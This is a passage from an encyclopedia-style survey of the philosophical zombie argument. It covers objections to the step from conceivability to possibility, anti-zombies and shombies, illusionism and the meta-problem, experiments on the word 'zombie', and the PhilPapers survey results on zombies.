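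In 2023, Mendonça and Telles de Menezes renewed the charge against the step from a scenario, which is only a coherent hypothesis, to a possible world. Chalmers had defended this step in a 2011 paper, partly by saying that conceivability and possibility are so strongly linked elsewhere that we should reject the supposed exceptions, such as a necessary God. Mendonça and Telles de Menezes object that whether there are exceptions is the point in dispute.

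Chalmers's argument would be circular if he assumed that no exceptions exist, but generalising from cases that both sides accept, such as water and Hesperus, is not circular. However, these cases may be a poor guide to consciousness, since we have no independent description of a zombie world.

They find a second circularity in the definitions. Chalmers describes worlds only in neutral terms, which rules out words like "water". He defines a neutral term as one whose primary and secondary intensions match. But intensions are functions from worlds, so we seem to need the worlds to decide which terms we may use to describe them.

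Chalmers suggests an approach in his 2013 reply that avoids this problem. We can define a transparent term, without mentioning worlds, as one whose referent is known to people who understand it. We can then construct worlds from complete, coherent sets of sentences in such terms. But a physicalist can still ask why a coherent set of sentences should represent a way things really could have been. Chalmers answers that we have no use for any narrower notion of possibility. This answer fails if Papineau is right that we need one to describe alternative causal histories.

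Cleeveley (2021), in *The a Priori Truth of Modal Rationalism*, argues that strong necessities are not genuinely conceivable, so there cannot be any. Wright (2018), in *counter conceivability again*, defends a weaker principle, on which lucidly conceiving of a situation is good evidence that it is possible, though other considerations can defeat that evidence. On this principle, someone who can lucidly conceive of zombies has a reason to reject physicalism, but she would have to weigh it against the reasons for accepting physicalism, such as its account of how experiences affect behaviour.

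## Parallel arguments with the opposite conclusion

Some critics of CP use it in arguments that parallel Chalmers's but have conclusions he cannot accept. Katalin Balog imagined a zombie who gives Chalmers's argument in a purely physical world, where its conclusion is false. Other philosophers argued that physicalism is conceivable too, in which case CP would imply that it is true.

### A zombie who argues for dualism

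In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog supposes for the sake of argument that there is a zombie world. A zombie twin of Frank Jackson lectures there against physicalism, in the same words that the real Jackson used in Oxford:

1. If physicalism is true, every truth follows a priori from the complete physical description of the world.
2. People are sometimes in pain.
3. "People are sometimes in pain" does not follow a priori from the physical description.
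4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The conclusion is false in the zombie's world, which contains nothing beyond the physical. Since the argument is valid, it must have a false premise there. Balog argues that this is premise 1, which plays the same role here as CP. If premise 1 is true at all, it is necessarily true, so if it is false in the zombie's world, it is also false in ours.

Balog then has to show that the other two premises are true when the zombie states them. The zombie's word "pain" cannot refer to pain, because his world has none. But whenever he says that he has a headache, he is in a certain brain state, and his friends explain why he takes an aspirin by saying that his head hurts. On most theories of reference, these links are enough for his word to refer to that brain state, so premise 2 is true. For premise 3, Balog holds that whether a thought is a priori depends on how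 its concepts are connected in reasoning. The zombie's concepts have the same connections as ours, so if we cannot deduce pain from physics, he cannot deduce what he calls "pain" either.

Chalmers rejects the zombie's second premise. His own argument relies on Q, the claim that someone is conscious, being true, and he thinks a zombie who says so is wrong. As in his case of the two arguing zombies, a zombie Dennett who denied that experiences exist would be right and a zombie Chalmers would be wrong. If he is right about this, the zombie's argument fails for a reason that does not apply to ours.

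Balog replies in *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock* that the zombie Dennett has no word for experience, so he cannot be denying that it exists. He is denying that there are states of the kind that zombies call "pain", which do exist. The zombie Chalmers is badly mistaken in thinking these states are non-physical, but people can refer to something while being wrong about what it is. Balog adds that if physicalism is true, the real Chalmers is making the same mistake.

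The outcome depends on how concepts of experience refer. The theories Balog cites would connect the zombie's word to his brain state. Chalmers thinks referring to experiences, like knowing about them, depends on acquaintance, which zombies lack. Someone who shares his view can reject the zombie's second premise and keep CP.

### Yogis and flurgs

Balog has another case that does not require zombies. She imagines yogis who are like us except that they can also detect some of their own brain states. They feel nothing when they do this and don't know how they do it. They just find themselves judging that a "flurg" has occurred. A flurg is a brain state, but according to Balog nobody could deduce from P that one has occurred. "P, and no flurg has occurred" is therefore conceivable but impossible, which seems to refute CP.

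Chalmers's reply to an example of Stephen Yablo's suggests an answer. Yablo proposed that "oval" applies to whatever shapes trigger a certain response in us, so nobody could work out a priori which mathematical figures are ovals. Chalmers replies that we could still know a priori that if certain figures trigger the response, they are ovals. Similarly, a yogi could reason that flurgs are whatever sets off her judgments about flurgs. She could then use P and her own location to identify that brain state and deduce when flurgs occur. Balog stipulates that yogis apply the word without any criteria, but this makes it unclear what a yogi should call a flurg if her world turned out differently, and therefore what the word's primary intension is.

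Balog later conceded that her 1999 objection works only against CP−, and not against a zombie argument that uses positive conceivability. A sensible yogi, she argues, would not conclude that flurgs are non-physical, because she has no grasp of what a flurg is, whereas we grasp pain through how it feels. Balog therefore proposes her own definition of positive conceivability, which requires a grasp of every property involved. A zombie does not grasp the state he calls "pain" in this way, so he cannot positively conceive of a world without it. The conceivability premise is therefore false in his argument but true in ours.

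### If physicalism is conceivable

Peter Marton in 1998 and Scott Sturgeon in 2000 used CP to argue for physicalism. They relied on S5, the standard logic of metaphysical possibility, in which what is necessary does not vary from world to world. If a statement is necessary at any possible world, it is necessary at ours. Chalmers presents their argument roughly as follows:

1. It is conceivable that physicalism is true of consciousness.
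2. So it is conceivable that "if P, then Q" is necessary.
3. By CP, it is possible that "if P, then Q" is necessary.
4. By S5, "if P, then Q" is necessary.

The same reasoning can support dualism. It is also conceivable that "if P, then Q" is not necessary, so by CP this is possible, and by S5 it is true. The two results contradict each other, so anyone who accepts S5 and both claims about conceivability has to reject CP.

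Yablo had used the same structure in 1999 with a necessary God. It seems conceivable both that an omniscient being exists necessarily and that no omniscient being does. CP implies that both are possible, but under S5 they cannot both be. If a theist believes in a necessary God whose existence is not a priori, she has a counterexample to CP only if she is right. Yablo needs only the premise that her view cannot be ruled out by reasoning.

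Chalmers counts such cases among the most serious challenges to CP, and he does not think that denying S5 is a promising reply. He points out that the problematic premises are about the whole range of possible worlds. Conceiving of an omniscient being is easy, but to conceive that it exists necessarily, one must conceive that every possible world contains it, even though a world without it is conceivable. That amounts to conceiving that CP is false. Chalmers thinks that CP is a priori, so ideal reasoning would rule this out. Given that zombies are conceivable, ideal reasoning would also rule out the necessity of "if P, then Q".

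He also mentions a fallback of restricting CP to claims about what a single world contains, which excludes claims about what is possible or necessary. The zombie argument would survive because it applies CP to "P and not Q", which is still allowed, but the arguments of Marton, Sturgeon and Yablo would fail because they apply CP to "Necessarily, if P, then Q".

### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, gives a version that is meant to avoid claims about the whole range of worlds. An anti-zombie matches a conscious person particle for particle and has no non-physical properties, but it has exactly the same experiences as that person. It lives in a world that is likewise a purely physical copy of ours. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies. Frankish argues:

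1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is physical.

Premise 2 applies CP. For premise 3, Frankish reasons that the physics of the anti-zombie world guarantees consciousness there, so the same physics guarantees it in our world too. Frankish sees no reason to believe that we also have a second, non-physical set of experiences.

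He thinks a person can conceive of an anti-zombie without thinking about other possible worlds, simply by conceiving that a certain pain is a certain brain event. A claim about necessity follows from this, but it is not part of what she conceives. If he is right, even Chalmers's restricted principle applies.

Frankish also claims that his argument needs no exception for Russellian monism, because it shows that the structure of physics is enough for consciousness, whatever fills that structure. This seems unjustified, because someone who imagines a purely physical duplicate with experiences may be imagining a world where the hidden nature of matter constitutes those experiences, as Russellian monists believe it does in ours.

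An interactionist can object that a purely physical copy of our world would not behave as ours does, because it would lack the effects of experience. Frankish replies by considering a world much like ours in which physical causes produce any effects that experience has in ours. The zombie argument and the anti-zombie argument can both be made about the people in that world, and they still have opposite conclusions.

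The disagreement is about the world that copies all of our physics and adds nothing. Its inhabitants are anti-zombies if they are conscious and zombies if they are not, so the possibility of either rules out the possibility of the other. Someone who accepts CP therefore cannot allow that both are ideally conceivable. Frankish concludes that a defender of the zombie argument must show that the idea of a zombie is coherent and also find something incoherent in the idea of an anti-zombie. Chalmers himself had said that the burden of proof lies on those who call a description contradictory.

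Many people find it hard to imagine that a pain could be activity in the brain. Frankish replies that this difficulty is irrelevant. It is harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were one person than that they were two, but reasoning alone can't rule out either possibility.

### Shombies and zoombies

The American philosopher Richard Brown conceived of the same creature as Frankish and called it a "shombie". He uses it to argue that dualism is false, rather than that physicalism is true. He also describes "zoombies", which match a conscious person in every non-physical respect but have no experience. If zoombies are possible, experience is not one of our non-physical properties.

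The zoombie is a weaker example than the shombie. A dualist thinks that a full list of someone's non-physical properties would include her experiences, so a being with all of those properties but no experience would be contradictory. The description of a zombie does not have this problem, because physicists can state P without mentioning experience.

In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown objects that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy had listed him among those who reject the step from conceivability to possibility, which he is willing to grant. He disputes an earlier step, from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". Shombies also seem conceivable to him and to others, and only one of the two can be ideally conceivable. He suspects people's intuitions follow the theories they already hold.

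Frankish thinks the natural response is to reject CP, which he calls "a two-edged sword". But he notes that a type-A materialist could keep CP, accept the anti-zombie argument and deny that zombies are conceivable. Yablo and Balog both use their arguments against CP, although Balog allows that it might hold for everything except truths about experience. Frankish reports that Marton also used CP to shift the burden of proof. If physicalism is false, it is false at every world, so a dualist who accepts CP has to show that physicalism is inconceivable.

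*The Problem of Zombie Minds*, a post on the same blog as Brown's, argues that if zombies were ideally conceivable, we could know that they lack consciousness, but that we cannot know this. The post considers the reply that zombies lack consciousness by definition, and says that this stipulation is why physicalists accuse the zombie argument of begging the question. But the stipulation alone does not beg the question, because it leaves open whether a physical duplicate of us could lack consciousness.

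A reader of Brown's post suggested that zombies have an advantage over shombies. Showing that zombies are possible takes only one zombie world, whereas shombies are possible only if there are no zombie worlds at all, just as it is easier to find a white crow than to establish that all crows are black. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answered that the two cases are exactly parallel, because in S5 a zombie world also excludes every shombie world. Brown added that he needs to conceive of only one world where consciousness is completely physical, because S5 and the necessity of identity then imply that there are no zombie worlds.

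Piccinini also pointed out that there can be both zombie worlds and shombie worlds in some non-standard logics, where what is possible can vary from world to world. Logicians call a world accessible from another if it is possible relative to that other world. A zombie world might be accessible from some worlds but not from ours. Physicalism rules out only zombie worlds that are accessible from ours. Piccinini has argued that defenders of the zombie argument beg the question if they assume that zombie worlds are accessible from our world.

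Chalmers intends CP as a claim about what is possible relative to our world. A physicalist who says that zombie worlds exist but are inaccessible from ours in effect rejects CP, so she still has to answer Chalmers's case for it. She also has to give up S5.

### Whether either side begs the question

Leaving Russellian monism aside, CP implies that zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be ideally conceivable. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are ideally conceivable. He allows that physicalism about consciousness may be conceivable at first sight, but doubts that it is conceivable in any stronger sense. He does not use the difficulty of imagining physicalism as a premise against it, and he thinks that physicalists may not use its conceivability as a premise either. His main reason for thinking physicalism inconceivable is that this follows from CP and the conceivability of zombies.

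Frankish replies that a physicalist can reason in the same way from the conceivability of anti-zombies to the inconceivability of zombies. He asks defenders of the zombie argument for a reason to reject anti-zombies that does not rest on the conceivability of zombies and does not refute physicalism by itself. A reason that refuted physicalism by itself would make the zombie argument redundant. Suppose, for example, that anyone with two concepts that refer directly could work out a priori whether they refer to the same thing. Nobody can work out a priori that pain is a brain state, so anti-zombies would be inconceivable. But the same premise would already show that physicalism is false, without any appeal to zombies.

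The two sides' positions differ somewhat, however. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable because physics implies only structure and function. This argument does not use CP, and type-B materialists accept its conclusion. Whether anti-zombies are ideally conceivable, by contrast, depends partly on whether CP is a priori. Someone persuaded by Chalmers's argument for a single space of worlds therefore has a reason to deny that anti-zombies are ideally conceivable, and the anti-zombie argument does not show that this reason is bad.

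It does limit how confident she can be. If she thinks there is an even chance that anti-zombies are ideally conceivable, she can give at most an even chance to CP and the conceivability of zombies both being true.

Balog points out that the premises of the zombie argument are supposed to be a priori, apart from the assumption that someone is conscious. Reasoning alone would then establish that physicalism is false if anyone is conscious, and physicalism about consciousness would be incoherent, like a false claim in arithmetic. Yet Chalmers agrees with Hawthorne that we would believe an oracle who told us that our world is purely physical, but he holds that an ideal reasoner who knew she was conscious would conclude that the oracle was wrong. These two views are consistent because we are not ideal reasoners, but they make the dualist's premises less obvious than they first appear.

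Balog's revised objection uses this consequence. She describes "illuminati", purely physical duplicates of us that have experiences, and argues that no reasoning rules them out. She uses her theory of phenomenal concepts to argue that identifying an experience with a physical state involves no contradiction. The objection makes no assumptions about what a zombie thinks or what its words refer to, so Chalmers's reply about the zombie's false premise does not apply. It also works against the version of the zombie argument that uses CP+. The physicalist needs only the negative conceivability of illuminati, because the dualist claims to have ruled them out a priori.

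Balog admits that CP would rule out illuminati if it were a priori. But she argues that CP is unlike "2 + 2 = 4", which people can verify without comparing whole theories of mind and possibility. Her objection explains why a physicalist need not accept CP, though it does not refute it.

Brown thinks science could break the deadlock. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H2O, even if someone could in principle have deduced it from physics. He expects progress on consciousness to come in the same way, from brain science and specific theories. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, is more doubtful, since dualists who agree that every physical event has a physical cause expect the same correlations between brains and experiences as physicalists.

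Balog suggests that dualism and physicalism may both be true, as descriptions of one reality in different vocabularies. It is hard to see how they could be if dualists say that a zombie world is possible and physicalists deny it. She answers that "possible" and "necessary" are among the words that belong to different conceptual schemes, so the two sides are not really contradicting each other.

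## Explanations of the zombie intuition, and what philosophers believe

The zombie and anti-zombie arguments both depend on what people find conceivable, and Richard Brown suspected that their theories influence this. Since about 2016, more philosophers have tried to explain where the zombie intuition comes from. If people would have this intuition whether or not consciousness is physical, it may be weak evidence about consciousness.

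### The meta-problem

The "hard problem" is to explain why brain processes come with experience. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks instead why people think there is a hard problem. He wants to explain "problem intuitions", his term for dispositions to judge, for example, that consciousness is not physical, that Mary learns something, or that a physical duplicate of us might lack consciousness.

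The explanation of the zombie intuition has to be "topic-neutral", meaning it must not mention consciousness. If every physical effect has a physical cause, such an explanation should exist for everything philosophers have said and written about zombies, and it would apply equally to a zombie philosopher.

Chalmers reviews about a dozen candidate explanations of the zombie intuition and tests several of them by comparing experience with belief. People can tell by introspection that they believe Paris is in France, but introspection reveals nothing about the brain processes involved. Such beliefs still do not seem mysterious to people in the way that pain does, so the fact that people cannot introspect the workings of their brains is not enough to explain the intuition.

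David Armstrong proposed an explanation of that sort in 1968, using an illusion in which a woman seems headless because a sheet covers her head. He suggested that people similarly go from not perceiving that consciousness is a brain process to perceiving that it is not one. Chalmers objects that failing to perceive something does not usually lead people to perceive its absence. For example, when one person's head blocks the view of another's, the second person does not seem headless.

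Derk Pereboom proposes that introspection might represent complicated brain states as simple felt qualities, much as vision represents colours as simple qualities of surfaces that have only complicated physical properties. Vision perhaps does this because it is an efficient way to keep track of which surfaces are alike. But very few people can accept that they themselves lack pains, although most can accept that objects lack the colours they seem to have. An explanation of the intuitions also has to explain this resistance.

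Chalmers tentatively prefers the related idea that when a robot sees a red square, its model of itself might represent only a simple relation to the square, "awareness", instead of the complex causal relation that actually holds. He adds that people seem to be directly acquainted with their experiences in a way they are not with their beliefs. The debunking arguments depend on a full topic-neutral explanation of this sense of acquaintance, which nobody has yet given.

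### Papineau on the conceptual gap

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published replies to Chalmers by 39 colleagues, according to Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*. In one of them, *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, Papineau (2019) finds it surprising that Chalmers's list of candidate explanations for the problem intuitions omits the "derivability gap". This is Papineau's term for the fact that nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths a priori. Papineau would have expected Chalmers to include it, because Chalmers had argued for more than twenty years that this gap makes consciousness seem hard to explain.

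Papineau thinks Chalmers was right to leave it out. Many other truths seem impossible to deduce from physics, but they do not puzzle people in the same way. Some philosophers say those gaps are shallower than the one between brain and experience, but others disagree. If experts cannot settle whether the gap for consciousness is special, ordinary people's puzzlement probably does not come from noticing that it is.

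Papineau thinks people start with a brute intuition that the mind is distinct from the brain. They then wonder how the brain "gives rise to" experience, as fire gives rise to smoke. Nobody wonders how H2O gives rise to water, because water is H2O. Papineau leaves open what causes the intuition, but thinks several causes may work together.

If Papineau is right, people may find it obvious that zombies are possible because they are already inclined towards dualism, in which case this reaction is not independent evidence for dualism. But the version of the zombie argument that uses CP− does not rely on that reaction. It starts from the derivability gap, which Papineau accepts, so he still has to reject CP.

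### Illusionism and the debunking argument

Keith Frankish, who devised the anti-zombie argument, gave the name "illusionism" to the view that consciousness involves an introspective illusion. Strong illusionists, including Frankish, hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Weak illusionists hold that it exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical.

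A strong illusionist therefore rejects the zombie argument's assumption that Q is true. She can even accept that "P and not Q" is possible, because she thinks it is true of our world.

Chalmers argues that only strong illusionism could dissolve the hard problem, because even if consciousness is physical, one can still ask why there is something it is like to have a brain like ours. Papineau answers that Chalmers uses "hard problem" in two senses. If the term means the problem intuitions, an ordinary physicalist can say they are mistaken and look for their causes. If it means the derivability gap, she can accept the gap and deny that it threatens physicalism.

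Chalmers sets out a debunking argument that an illusionist could use:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers have made the same kind of argument about God and morality. For example, if evolution would have given people their moral beliefs whether or not there were objective moral truths, it would be luck if those beliefs were correct.

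Chalmers gives three replies on behalf of realists, who believe that consciousness exists. The first is that experiences are part of our beliefs about them, so a topic-neutral account might explain everything we share with zombies but would not fully explain these beliefs. The second is that acquaintance with our experiences justifies our beliefs about them, whatever caused the beliefs. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) also treats acquaintance as the key, but finds it unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience could provide data for a theory of experience.

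His third reply concerns the word "independent". Someone could explain a person's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain, and the same brain processes could have occurred without a table. The belief can still be justified if a table in fact caused it. Similarly, a topic-neutral explanation of our beliefs does not mention consciousness, but consciousness may still be among their causes. To support step 2, the illusionist would have to show that consciousness plays no part in the processes the explanation describes.

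The first two replies do not help against a second argument, which concerns intuitions and coincidence:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation and the intuitions are correct, this is a coincidence.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. Therefore the intuitions are not correct.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in a 2008 essay that Chalmers quotes. He argued that if experience has no effects, the physical part of Chalmers writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers turn out to be right "by a separate and additional miracle".

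Chalmers thinks the best answer is that consciousness carries out the processes that produce the intuitions, much as neurons carry out a computation that we can describe without mentioning neurons. Interactionists and Russellian monists can both say this. But if zombies are possible, something else could have carried out the same processes, and Chalmers admits that consciousness can then look like "a fortunate and optional extra".

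The Norwegian philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch holds a view that could remove the coincidence. On her view, experiences are causal powers by their nature, and on a strong version of it, nothing else could play their causal roles. But a realist who accepts both this and CP has to reject the zombie argument's first premise, that zombies are conceivable.

### Whether the intuition is still evidence

Suppose scientists find a topic-neutral explanation of the zombie intuition that would hold whether or not consciousness is physical. We should then expect people to have the intuition in either case, so their having it would not favour dualism.

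But Chalmers's premise is that zombies are conceivable, not that people think they are. Whatever causes people to believe the premise, they can still assess it by looking for a contradiction in the description of a zombie or by considering his argument from structure and function. Debunking is strongest against the intuition behind that argument, that there is more to experience than its functions, because people cannot check that intuition the way they can check a sum.

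Chalmers thinks there is better evidence for consciousness than any intuition. He argues that people sometimes feel pain, but that if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, so strong illusionism is false. Illusionists reply that their theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious.

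In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) accepts that people have a powerful intuition that phenomenal consciousness is real, but thinks the rational policy for now is to distrust it and see how far illusionist research can get. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify still believing in consciousness once all the intuitions about it have been explained away. He thinks a realist could answer only with extravagant metaphysics, such as a separate mental substance.

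White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that research on the meta-problem is unlikely to settle the hard problem. Each main position can explain why people talk about consciousness as they do, and White thinks nobody can choose among these explanations without already assuming one of the positions. A topic-neutral explanation would still be progress for illusionists, who need one to make their view credible.

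### Experiments with non-philosophers

In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether people find zombies conceivable. In related work, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo had found that people judge a phenomenon harder for science to explain when it involves subjective experience or when each person has privileged access to it.

In *Zombie intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) tested whether the word "zombie" affects people's judgments. When a word has several related senses and one is much more familiar, people may keep drawing inferences from the familiar sense even when the context rules it out. Fischer and Sytsma call this linguistic salience bias. Someone reading about a philosophical zombie might assume it has no inner life because film zombies seem to have none.

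*Zombie Intuitions* reports four surveys, an experiment and three studies of large collections of text. One text study looked at the twenty nouns that most often follow "zombie" in a corpus of American English. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions*, these nouns strongly suggest film zombies, as in "zombie apocalypse" and "zombie plague". The main study described a creature physically and behaviourally just like us but without consciousness, and compared responses when it was called a "zombie" with responses when it was called a "duplicate".

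Participants responded differently depending on what the zombie was called, as Fischer and Sytsma had predicted. Liu (2022) reports in *All is Dark Inside* that when it was called a "duplicate", most participants did not find it positively conceivable even at first sight. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the hard problem seems to be a problem of principle only because philosophers rely on defective intuitions.

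Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, doubts that the word "zombie" matters so much. Philosophers had made similar arguments for years under other labels, including Keith Campbell's "imitation man", and he thinks these seemed about as effective. The Mary and inverted spectrum cases do not need the word either.

Frankish (2022), although an illusionist, suggests that the word "duplicate" may bias people in the other direction. Conceiving of a zombie requires letting the laws of nature vary, as does imagining a duplicate of fire that does not burn. Participants may instead have imagined a duplicate under our own laws, along with everything those laws produce. Chalmers expects such a duplicate to be conscious too, so these participants may not have disagreed with him.

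### The PhilPapers surveys

Professional philosophers are less likely to misunderstand the question. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report in *What do philosophers believe?* a survey of regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments, nearly all in English-speaking countries. Of the 1,972 people they contacted, 931 completed it between 8 November and 1 December 2009. One of the survey's thirty questions was "Zombies: inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible?"

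A second survey ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020. It covered a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The last column includes only the 648 respondents from departments comparable to those in the first survey.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020, all | 2020, comparable departments |
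|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable but not possible | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| Inconceivable | 16.0 | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| Other | 25.1 | 22.5 | 30.1 |

The first and last columns give a fairer comparison than the first two, which look almost identical. The first and last count people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough under "other", while the middle column leaves them out. Between the first and last columns, belief that zombies are possible and belief that they are inconceivable both fell by about three points. Among people who took both surveys, however, the share who considered zombies possible rose slightly, from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent, so there is no clear trend.

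In both surveys, well over half of respondents considered zombies conceivable, but most of this group denied that zombies are possible. CP is therefore more controversial among philosophers than the first premise. Strong illusionism has little support. In 2020, 4.5 per cent of those who answered a separate question about consciousness chose eliminativism, the option closest to strong illusionism. On another question, 62 per cent said there is a hard problem and 30 per cent said there is not.

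The categories do not exactly match the positions in the debate. A type-B materialist would answer "conceivable but not metaphysically possible", but so might a Russellian monist who accepts CP and thinks that zombies are only primarily possible. In 2009, the correlation between believing that zombies are possible and rejecting physicalism was only about 0.25, although nearly everyone who writes about the argument agrees that physicalism is false if zombies are possible.

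Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a view's popularity is evidence for it, since philosophers may not converge on the truth as scientists do. Specialists in the philosophy of mind were less likely than other philosophers to call zombies possible, which might reflect their expertise or only the theories common in their field. The survey is better evidence that philosophers misjudge one another's views. Leaving aside "other" answers, the 216 philosophers who guessed the results estimated on average that 36.5 per cent would choose "metaphysically possible", while the true figure was 31.1 per cent.
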